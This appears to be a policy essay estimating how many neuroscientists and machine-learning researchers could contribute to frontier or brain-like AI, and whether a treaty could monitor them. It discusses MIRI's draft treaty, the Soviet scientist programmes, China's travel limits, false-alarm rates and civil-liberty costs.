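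The project involved, on a tiny scale, much of what a contributor to a training effort does. The author cleaned a large collection of text, wrote a formula for scoring the network's errors and held back some of the data to test whether the network had just memorised its examples. The author could not learn from it how to split a model among thousands of chips, recover when some of them fail, or predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. The project also relied on commercial models from Voyage AI and OpenAI to process the text.

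Experimental judgement probably carries over better than engineering. Brain recordings are noisy, so a good experimenter learns to measure how much a result varies before believing a small difference. The best human researchers in TasteVal worked the same way. A neuroscientist who has this habit but lacks programming experience could now have an AI agent write the code.

Laboratory technique has much less use in AI. In the 2023 survey, 10,516 people used microscopes or other cell-imaging equipment and 9,820 used products for animal care and surgery, compared with 5,860 who used specialised scientific software. Knowledge of the brain is harder to value. Someone who has spent 20 years studying how synapses change might notice an error in a proposed brain-like algorithm that no AI researcher would. But the project could get that help by talking to the person for a few hours or reading their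 papers, without employing them.

### Scientists who have already moved

AI laboratories recruit from other sciences, though the best-documented cases come from physics and mathematics. In a May 2025 article carried by Gulf Times, Reuters reported that the talent-data firm Zeki had found Anthropic hiring theoretical physicists and other AI companies hiring people from quantum computing. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that his team included mathematicians who would not have entered AI if it had been advancing more slowly. Anthropic also employs mathematicians, including Levent Alpöge.

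These recruits suggest that mathematical ability can make up for a lack of experience in machine learning, at least when an established laboratory provides colleagues and chips. They are weak evidence of how a typical physicist would do, because the laboratories picked them carefully and journalists rarely hear about recruits who fail. American universities awarded 1,932 doctorates in physics and 2,004 in mathematics and statistics in 2024, about three times as many as in neuroscience. If we assume that one in 20 of these graduates had the ability and interest, nearly 200 people a year could enter AI from these two fields in one country. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together gained perhaps 500 technical contributors a year between 2023 and 2026, on the cautious estimate made earlier.

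Neuroscientists have worked in AI companies for years, some of them in senior positions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google also has a team that maps the connections between neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a ten-year collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, an American research institute, that produced a complete wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. The diagram covers 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. People who make such maps use AI to analyze enormous sets of images, so they are probably better prepared for a large training effort than most neuroscientists.

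Nobody seems to have counted the neuroscientists at frontier laboratories. Author lists sometimes give a person's role, but not the subject of their degree.

Neuroscientists in American universities have reason to look for work elsewhere. The Society for Neuroscience reports that federal agencies froze or cancelled billions of dollars in grants in 2025, and that the president's budget request would have cut the National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, by more than 40 per cent, but a Senate committee voted for a small increase. Most people in The Transmitter's survey expected a major reduction in the American scientific workforce, and some expected researchers to move to companies. AI companies can also pay far more than universities. But none of this shows that many neuroscientists have moved to AI companies. Those who say they are thinking of leaving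 may stay, or go into medicine or to another country.

### Companies trying to build brain-inspired AI

Some organisations hire neuroscientists to develop new kinds of AI. Older examples include the Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the neuroscience company Numenta, and the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation. The best-funded recent one is Flourish, a start-up in New York. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) says Bezos, Amazon's founder, provided about a fifth of the money, and other investors included GV, Alphabet's venture-capital arm. The investment valued Flourish at $2.5 billion.

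Flourish wants its models to use much less electricity than language models do. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which fits a 20-watt brain and a 600-watt card. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, adds that investors seem to be betting on continuous learning as well as efficiency. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn continuously, as people do. Lower power consumption alone would matter much less, because a model that is cheap to run can still be very expensive to train.

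Flourish had hired only about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March 2026, according to Hoodline. It may have grown since then, as it hired those people before the investment became public. Greg Wayne of Google DeepMind is among the well-known people connected with the company. Two dozen people is half the median core team at today's laboratories, and not far above the 15 people that Byrnes's figures imply for the last stage of building a superintelligence. Ten companies of this size would employ only about 240 people.

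Flourish's money matters more than its size. At Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of $200,000 for the compute in one human lifetime of learning, its $500 million would pay for 2,500 attempts of that size if it spent nothing on staff. It also has more than the $321 million that the American government gave in 2025 to the BRAIN Initiative, its programme for developing tools to study the brain. So a team of a few dozen can now afford a search that only large companies could afford before, although investors may lose patience after far fewer than 2,500 failures.

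Flourish also has a data centre in its building, so its founders evidently expect some of their work to need more computing power than a gaming PC has. A government that monitored data centres might notice one like this, depending on its size.

AI companies compete for neuroscientists with makers of brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) lists $4.32 billion raised by 31 such companies, including $1.24 billion by Neuralink. Science Corporation, another of the 31, announced a further $400 million in November 2026. These companies need people who can interpret noisy neural signals, and many of those people could probably also work on brain-inspired AI. The interface companies may be keeping them out of AI for now, but they are also training neuroscientists to use machine learning, and those employees could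 move to AI later.

### From neuroscientists to possible recruits

A rough calculation shows how many neuroscientists might join. It starts from 100,000 people and multiplies by three shares, all of them assumptions. Suppose that 10 per cent work in computational neuroscience, 30 per cent of those could train large networks after some preparation, and 20 per cent of those would be willing to do so for an AI project:

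100,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 600

If we also assume shares of 20, 50 and 50 per cent, the result is 5,000. It depends just as much on the starting number, so the table repeats the calculation with the other figures.

| Starting group | Size | Able to contribute | Able and willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the 2025 meeting | 21,093 | 630 to 2,100 | 130 to 1,050 |
| World, if 73% of neuroscientists are American | 48,000 | 1,400 to 4,800 | 290 to 2,400 |
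| World, round figure | 100,000 | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 5,000 |
| World, if 17% are American | 204,000 | 6,100 to 20,400 | 1,200 to 10,200 |

The assumption about computational neuroscientists has the most support. Surveys suggest 18 to 22 per cent, counting everyone with an interest, and conference attendance suggests about 5 per cent, counting only specialists. Using 5 per cent would halve the lower figures in the table.

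There seems to be no survey of how many computational neuroscientists could train large networks, and the number depends on how large the networks are. If brain-like AGI needs ten chips, as Byrnes expects, an estimate of 50 per cent may be too low, since anyone who trains networks on a gaming card could learn to use ten better chips. If it needs 18,000 chips, even 30 per cent looks far too high, because hardly any university researcher has used a cluster of that size.

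Willingness is the least certain of the three, and it can change quickly. Flourish's investors could double its salaries in a week, while a government ban would deter most people. The number of people able to contribute, willing or not, is therefore more useful for judging what a government would have to monitor. On the round figure, that group includes 3,000 to 10,000 neuroscientists.

That is about as many people as the 5,000 to 13,000 who now contribute to frontier models. But the neuroscientists would need a year or two to learn the work those contributors have already done, and they would add little to a language-model project that a good programmer could not. They would matter most if someone found that better AI depended on understanding the brain, and even then mainly before the method became public.

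### Machine-learning researchers without clusters

If frontier AI needed less compute, people who know how to train neural networks but don't have enough chips could also work on it. Most academic machine-learning researchers are in this position. At present they can contribute to a frontier model only if a laboratory hires them. If a few dozen or a few hundred chips were enough, many could work at their own universities or start a company with a few friends.

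NeurIPS had 25,677 authors in 2025. If 80 per cent of them lack access to a frontier cluster, and half of those could train a model on a few hundred chips, the total is about 10,300 people. Both shares are assumptions. Authors at one conference are also only part of the field. Digital Science counts 65,000 active AI researchers in China and the United States together, and the same shares would give 26,000.

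On these figures, the machine-learning researchers would at least equal the 3,000 to 10,000 able neuroscientists, and could outnumber them by almost nine to one. Machine learning also has more new doctorates. In 2024, American universities awarded 295 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 220 in data mining and machine learning. If 10 to 20 per cent of new neuroscience doctorates are computational, they awarded 124 to 248 in computational neuroscience. The real gap is wider, because many people who study machine learning receive one of the 1,772 doctorates labelled computer science. Doctorates labelled artificial intelligence also rose by 77 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while those in neuroscience rose by 22 per cent.

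The two groups overlap, so adding their totals would count some people twice. COSYNE invites AI researchers as well as neuroscientists, and some people publish at both COSYNE and NeurIPS.

How many outsiders could join depends on how far compute needs fall. Cutting a training run of Grok 4's size from 160,000 chips to 18,000 would help a few large companies and hardly any academics. At 600 chips, some well-equipped universities could take part, and at 44, many university departments and small firms could too. Researchers with the most chips would therefore be able to build frontier AI first. Most of those who joined would do so without learning any neuroscience, because they could use the same published algorithm as everyone else, and it would consist of mathematics and code even if its inventor got the idea from a brain.

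### Discovering an algorithm and copying it

Far fewer people could discover a brain-like algorithm than could use it once someone else had. The same was true of the transformer. Eight people wrote the main paper about it in 2017, and today an estimated 5,000 to 13,000 people contribute to frontier models, almost all of which use the design. Other people could also have invented it, but nobody in 2016 could have listed them.

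We can roughly estimate how many people are looking. If a tenth of computational neuroscientists study general principles of learning, rather than, say, how the eye detects movement, that would be about 100 of the people at COSYNE, or about 450 of those who expressed an interest at the 2023 meeting. If one in 100 NeurIPS authors also works on learning methods very unlike today's, the total is between 360 and 710. Both shares are guesses. Flourish's two dozen staff, if all of them worked on the problem, would be 3 to 7 per cent of that group. Most of these people will never find anything important, and the person who does may be outside the group.

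Small teams outside the large laboratories sometimes produce new designs. Dastin's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* describes two researchers who unveiled a different type of AI model in August 2026, apparently developed on their own without a frontier laboratory's staff. Their company says the model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt, about 5 million times as many as leading models usually accept. The model is not brain-inspired, and taking in more data doesn't make it more generally capable. Recruiters already knew of both researchers, because they had earlier been candidates to lead Project Prometheus, an AI company that Bezos backs.

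How many people could copy a discovery depends on what its inventors release. If they published working code and trained parameters, anyone who could follow instructions and rent the chips could use it, which could easily mean hundreds of thousands of people. If they published only a paper, copying the discovery would take people who could write the program themselves and work out why it failed at first. The machine-learning researchers and neuroscientists who might manage this number between 13,000 and 36,000, before allowing for overlap. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months without AI agents that turn papers into code, and such agents would raise the number of people who could copy a discovery from a paper.

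The inventors might also reveal only an impressive result. Rivals would then have to find the algorithm themselves, though knowing it existed would help. The few hundred people already searching would be best placed to succeed. Companies would probably put thousands more to work on the problem within weeks, and the inventors' colleagues would become extremely expensive to keep.

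## Whether a pool of this size could be monitored

Monitoring AI specialists means tracking who has the relevant skills, where they work and whether they take part in prohibited projects. Payroll records could show the first two for most of the 5,000 to 13,000 people who contribute to frontier models today, but not the third, because someone employed at a robotics firm can work on a banned training method at night.

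The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI relies mainly on keeping track of chips, but it also contains the fullest proposal for monitoring people. Governments have already tried parts of this idea. In the 1990s the United States helped pay former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and China now limits foreign travel by its leading AI staff.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would do

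Article VIII restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over unmonitored sites, better methods of manufacturing AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. An international Research Controls division would sort the restricted topics into banned ones and controlled ones, which governments would allow but monitor. It would also be illegal to help with banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

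Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, one agency in each country would stay in touch with researchers who work near the restricted topics, explain where the boundary lies and punish anyone who crosses it. It would also run a secure channel for people who make a restricted discovery by accident. So that countries could check on each other, the United States and China would interview current and former researchers, track their employment status and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Another version, *Article IX* on the website If Anyone Builds It, assigns the interviews and audits to an international agency, which would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts". Tax records already show who employs most people, but tracking people's movements takes border records or something more intrusive.

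Other measures would encourage people to cooperate. Article X would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that a country outside the treaty would have to spend more to hire them.

Under the treaty, inspectors could also find signs of restricted research that no one had admitted to. The treaty allows medium-sized training runs with approval, and inspectors would check that these used only approved methods. If they found an unfamiliar algorithm, someone had probably done restricted research, even if the inspectors didn't know who.

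Scher and colleagues would also allow restrictions on other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics (mapping the connections between neurons), if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

Many of these ideas come from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have an easier job in one respect because they can put cameras and seals on what they monitor. Scher and colleagues quote the International Atomic Energy Agency as having more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material. Monitoring people depends much more on asking them questions and on somebody being willing to talk.

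### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons institutes could barely pay their staff. In the mid-1990s the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, repeatedly heard an estimate that a mid-level researcher earned about $100 a month. Western governments feared that some of these researchers would sell their knowledge. In 1994 the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow to pay them for peaceful research, and a similar centre operated in Ukraine. Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for tracking researchers' employment.

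The United States provided $227 million for the two centres between 1994 and 2001. At $100 a month, that would cover about 189,000 years of a researcher's pay, although much of the money presumably went on equipment, administration and higher wages.

In 1996 a committee of the National Academies called the ISTC modest in cost and successful. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, had found in 1995 that the centre had "made a good beginning". But according to the National Academies, the auditors also noted that grants did not always cover all of a scientist's time and that most recipients still worked at weapons institutes, so a scientist could split the day between a peaceful project and weapons work.

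A second audit, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found a more basic gap in 2001. The State Department, the programme's main sponsor, was most worried about senior weapons scientists, but seven years in it still lacked complete information on how many there were and where they worked. It also had no access to some of them.

The Energy Department ran a separate programme, which by late 2007 had started 929 projects at about 200 facilities, according to Bellona (2008), an environmental group that follows Russian nuclear affairs. The department said it had engaged nearly 17,000 scientists. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that auditors examined 97 projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,500 people involved claimed no weapons expertise. If the same was true of the whole programme, it reached fewer than 8,500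 of the people it was meant for. The department rejected the auditors' advice to reassess whether the programme was still necessary.

None of these reviews could measure how many scientists would have sold their knowledge without the grants, which was the result that mattered most. The grants also seem to have worked better for keeping scientists employed than for finding out what they were doing.

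The same approach would cost far more in AI. At Anthropic's average personnel cost of almost $1.3 million per employee a year, $227 million would pay for about 175 people for one year. Former AI developers would probably accept less if a treaty had ended their highly paid jobs. At $200,000 each, placements for 5,000 to 13,000 people would cost $1 billion to $2.6 billion a year, which a group of rich countries could afford. But a grant that lifted a Soviet physicist out of poverty might mean little to an engineer with several million dollars in savings.

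### China's travel limits

China has gradually tightened travel limits on AI staff. In March 2025, the authorities reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). A year later, while Meta was trying to buy the AI company Manus, they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China (CISTEC, *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》*, 2026, a Japanese briefing on export controls). By May 2026, leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, reportedly needed official permission to go abroad (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026).

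By late September, officials had extended these limits to more company founders and executives and, in some cases, to their spouses and children. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report, says officials plan to add more people over time. The limits are not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether they cover the families of everyone on the list. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report, says even short private trips need approval.

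A published regulation that took effect on 15 September gives exit bans a firmer legal basis. Article 4 lets government departments stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, point out that such a ban requires a violation, and that a person's occupation or employer alone is not sufficient grounds. The reported permission system depends on people's jobs, so it apparently rests on some other authority.

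These limits are good evidence that a determined state can draw up a list of important AI staff at private companies and check it at the border, but much weaker evidence that a treaty could stop prohibited research. China wants the people on its list to keep building frontier AI, as long as they do it in China, so enforcing the limits doesn't require finding out what anyone is working on. Neither the length of the list nor the number of people who have evaded it is public.

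### False alarms

Even an accurate screening system can produce mostly false alarms when very few people are guilty. Suppose that five people in a pool are working on a prohibited project, and that an agency screens everyone once, using interviews, job records and tips. The screening catches 80 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If N is the size of the pool, the share of alarms that are real is

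(0.8 × 5) ÷ (0.8 × 5 + 0.01 × (N − 5))

The agency should catch four of the five violators whatever the size of the pool. Among 1,000 people it would also flag about ten innocent people, so 29 per cent of its alarms would be real. Among 20,000 it would flag about 200 innocent people, and only 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Among 200,000 it would flag about 2,000, and 0.2 per cent would be real.

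The calculation keeps the number of violators at five because a project needs a certain number of people, no matter how many others have the skill. If violators were a fixed share of the pool, the percentage of alarms that are real would not fall as the pool grew.

A second, independent test would help considerably. If it had the same error rates as the first, real violators would make up 97 per cent of the people who failed both tests in the pool of 1,000, 62 per cent in the pool of 20,000 and 14 per cent in the pool of 200,000. But two tests of the same person are rarely independent. Someone who is nervous in one interview will probably be nervous in the next, and a violator with a good cover story can use it in both.

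The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also optimistic. Suppose the agency investigated everybody who left a frontier laboratory. DeepSeek's author lists suggest that roughly 6 to 14 per cent of its technical staff leave each year, nearly all of them presumably for ordinary reasons. With 13,000 contributors and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the agency would flag 1,300 innocent people, and 0.3 per cent of its alarms would be real. To reduce the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, it would have to satisfactorily explain nine in ten departures before raising an alarm.

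A large state could afford the work. If each investigation took two weeks, 80 investigators could handle 2,000 alarms a year. The greater burden would fall on the people under suspicion. If the agency screened everyone annually for ten years and wrongly flagged different people each time, almost one innocent person in ten would be investigated at least once.

### How large a team can stay hidden

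Investigators don't have to identify every violator. If they notice one member of a secret team, they may find the rest, so a larger team is easier to discover. If each of n members has a 10 per cent chance of coming to the agency's attention during the project, independently of the others, the chance that it notices at least one is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

By this calculation, a team of 31, the size of DeepSeek's recurring core, would have a 96 per cent chance of being discovered. The chance would be 79 per cent for the 15 people that Byrnes's estimates imply for the last stage of brain-like AGI, and 41 per cent for a team of five. AI tools that let a smaller team do the same work would therefore also make the team harder to find.

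The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each member's risk of being noticed is independent. Members of a secret project share an employer, a building and a cover story, and a government behind the project can hide all of them at once. Suppose that half of all projects are so well protected that nobody ever notices a member, however large the team, while in the other half each member has a 20 per cent chance of attracting attention. The average risk per person is still 10 per cent, but the chance of discovering a team of 31 falls from 96 to 50 per cent, and the chance of discovering a team of five falls from 41 to 34 per cent.

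Recruitment creates a different risk for a secret project, because everyone who turns down an offer knows that something is going on. If one candidate in three accepts, a project that needs 31 people has to approach 93, which leaves 62 potential witnesses. If each witness has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the project, the agency has a 96 per cent chance of hearing about it. A team of five leaves only ten witnesses and a 40 per cent chance of a report. Doubling each witness's chance of reporting would raise that to 65 per cent. Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers could therefore do more against small teams than a longer register of names. It would do nothing against five friends who already trusted one another and didn't need to recruit strangers.

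### Civil liberties and abuse by governments

Nearly everyone monitored would have done nothing wrong. People who work on nuclear weapons accept restrictions before they learn any secrets, but most AI researchers learned their skills openly and never agreed to interviews or limits on what they publish.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and propose to keep them narrow. They prefer verification methods that intrude as little as possible and would keep sensitive information confidential. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But the Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear restrictions violate freedom of speech. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen.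 In 1979 the government sued to stop the American magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule. A ban on teaching or publishing better training methods would raise the same free speech question for thousands of researchers, and much of what they teach is ordinary mathematics.

The burden on the people monitored would depend on the method. Placing auditors at a few companies would affect them mainly at work, and they could change jobs to avoid the auditors. Tracking their whereabouts would also intrude on their lives outside work.

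Governments could also use the system for other purposes. A list of skilled people to monitor could easily become a list of people forbidden to resign, criticise the government or leave the country. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some of this risk but think uncontrolled development would be worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in charge of a superintelligence. That argument supports the treaty only for readers who share their view of where AI is heading. Even if they are right, the treaty could still be abused, so they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries at once.

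China's recent rules illustrate the danger. Under Article 6 of the new regulation, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials need not tell someone about an exit ban if doing so could affect national security. That person might learn of the ban only at the airport, and officials may never have to present evidence against them.

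Such rules would also weaken the treaty's safeguards. An offer of asylum does little for a whistleblower who needs permission to travel, and even less if their spouse and children need it too. The draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could discourage the researcher from mentioning a secret government project. Negotiators could insist on private interviews and free exit for researchers and their families, but China would be reluctant to agree, given how much effort it now puts into keeping these people at home.

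### Emigration, hidden skills and ageing lists

Free exit would also make it easier for researchers to move to a country that has not signed the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few emigrants could greatly strengthen a project there. It proposes that the ban on helping with prohibited research apply to a country's citizens wherever they live, so that they would risk arrest abroad. It also proposes that governments discourage people with sensitive knowledge from even visiting countries outside the treaty.

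Current migration is mostly in a less worrying direction. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way. Researchers who move between the two countries would remain covered by a treaty that both had signed. But in Carnegie's count, a quarter of NeurIPS authors are in neither country, which is about 6,400 people if the sample is representative. A treaty that only the United States and China joined would not cover them, though most are potential entrants at best.

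Strict border controls might also stop the wrong people. Li, an analyst at the Singaporean research institute RSIS, says in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. Slowing the spread of tacit knowledge would help keep the pool small, but a prohibited project would gain most from the few experienced people who could still travel.

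People might also hide what they can do. Existing contributors would find this difficult, because their employers have paid them, given them access to clusters and often credited them on papers. Potential entrants could do it easily, since a physicist who had learned to train models at home, for example, would not be on any laboratory's payroll and could choose not to mention the skill.

People have a reason to understate their skills if governments respond to those who come forward with penalties or travel bans, and to exaggerate them if governments offer paid placements. The Energy Department's programme seems to have suffered from exaggeration, since it paid so many people without weapons expertise. For an agency trying to build a complete register, including too many people may be the better mistake, because it wastes some money but misses fewer of the people who pose a risk.

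Any register would also go out of date as newcomers arrived, and this would happen quickly at a laboratory growing as fast as DeepSeek. In the Soviet case, Bellona reports that Congressman John Dingell asked whether American grants had "perversely funded a younger generation" of Russian weapons scientists. Institutes that stayed open with American help could keep hiring, so a list of Soviet-era scientists gradually covered a smaller share of the relevant people.

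A treaty that stopped frontier training would slow this process, because laboratories would no longer bring in thousands of newcomers a year. Some existing skill might also fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected of bomb designers. But the MIRI draft would leave small training runs unmonitored, so students could keep learning the basics, and AI agents could write much of their code. An agency would need new names from universities and employers every year and could never be sure it had them all.

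### From leaders to potential entrants

Monitoring is so much harder for some tiers than for others that "monitoring AI researchers" could mean several different policies. The table shows the results of the same screening test for groups of different sizes, assuming that each group contains five violators and that the test has an 80 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Group | Estimated size | False alarms per screening | Share of alarms that are real |
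|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 50 to 100 | fewer than 1 | 81 to 90% |
| Core contributors | 500 to 1,300 | 5 to 13 | 24 to 45% |
| Contributors | 5,000 to 13,000 | 50 to 130 | 3 to 7% |
| Potential entrants | 20,000 or more | 200 or more | 2% or less |
| People able to copy a brain-like algorithm from a paper | 13,000 to 36,000 | 130 to 360 | 1 to 3% |
| People able to build brain-like AGI once it is widely known | about 100,000 | about 1,000 | 0.4% |

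A government could monitor the leaders with very few staff. Most are famous in the field, and one official could keep in touch with several of them. Monitoring them would be enough only if every project needed one of them to succeed, and OpenAI has already shown that deputies can take over. A secret project would have a strong reason to choose a deputy whom nobody was watching.

Core contributors are still few enough for an agency to know individually, and about 16 laboratories employ most of them. The agency would have to ask those laboratories for names, because public author lists are too inconsistent to show who the core contributors are. It would also need the names of people who have left the laboratories, including those who founded start-ups.

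There are too many contributors for that kind of personal attention, but monitoring is easier because most of them work at a few companies. Of the estimated 7,750 to 12,750 contributors worldwide, 65 to 78 per cent work for the five developers with the largest training runs. Auditors placed in those companies could therefore observe much of the work that most contributors do. The 50 to 130 false alarms per screening would be unpleasant for the people involved but manageable for the agency. The main gap in monitoring would be former employees, whose number grows every year.

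Monitoring potential entrants individually makes little sense. They work at hundreds of universities and firms, most will never try to build a frontier model, and any register of them would be incomplete as soon as it was compiled. Governments could instead watch institutions, grants and publications. Scher and colleagues suggest that national restrictions could begin with funding and publishing, on the grounds that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Such restrictions would discourage much research without requiring a file on each researcher, but they would not deter someone with private money and no wish to publish.

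Gaps in any of these systems matter much less while frontier training needs enormous clusters. The draft treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 16 such chips about 2,500 years, so a highly skilled team could evade every interviewer and still be unable to finish such a run. The team might do useful work on algorithms, which is the main reason to monitor people as well as chips, but it would need a large cluster to use the results at full scale.

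### If brain-like AGI widened the pool

Byrnes's upper estimate for training a brain-like AGI is 6 × 10²² operations, which the same 16 chips could complete in about three and a half months. The run would be illegal without approval because it exceeds 10²² operations, but inspectors would have no reason to visit a group of chips within the legal size. If he is right about the hardware, chip controls would stop working, and the monitoring of people would have to replace them.

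The number of people to monitor before a discovery might be quite small. By a rough guess, 360 to 710 people work on learning methods very unlike today's, and screening all of them would produce only four to seven false alarms. But nobody could identify all these people, and until the discovery, the successful project would look like hundreds of unsuccessful ones.

The draft's option to restrict brain-inspired research might also take effect too late. Governments would use it once the approach seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Officials who waited for clear evidence would have to agree on a ban, write the rules and find the relevant people within the two years that Byrnes expects between the first impressive results and superintelligence.

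Acting earlier would mean restricting research that might never contribute to AI. Perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 neuroscientists have skills that a brain-inspired project could use, and many of them study disease, perception or memory. Scher and colleagues name connectomics, which includes the mapping of a fruit fly's brain, as a possible addition to the restrictions. They hope research restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, but that would be much harder if the restrictions covered part of neuroscience.

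Monitoring would work best shortly after a discovery, if its inventors had kept it secret. Only about 15 people might understand the method, and a government that learned who they were could offer them money, protection and lawful work. They could report the discovery through Article IX's secure channel for accidental discoveries, but they would have to recognise what they had found and prefer a confidential report to publication or a very large fortune.

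Publication would end that opportunity, because tens of thousands of people could copy the algorithm from a paper. An agency would then have to stop every one of many independent teams. If 20 teams of five tried, and each had a 41 per cent chance of being discovered, about 12 would go unnoticed. The chance of finding all 20 would be roughly one in 57 million.

Chip controls would still have some value if efficiency gains were more modest. If frontier training came to need 625 chips, a secret project would still need 39 times the number that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities. If it came to need 44, the project would need almost three times that limit. Governments could lower the limit as efficiency improved further, but eventually it would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.
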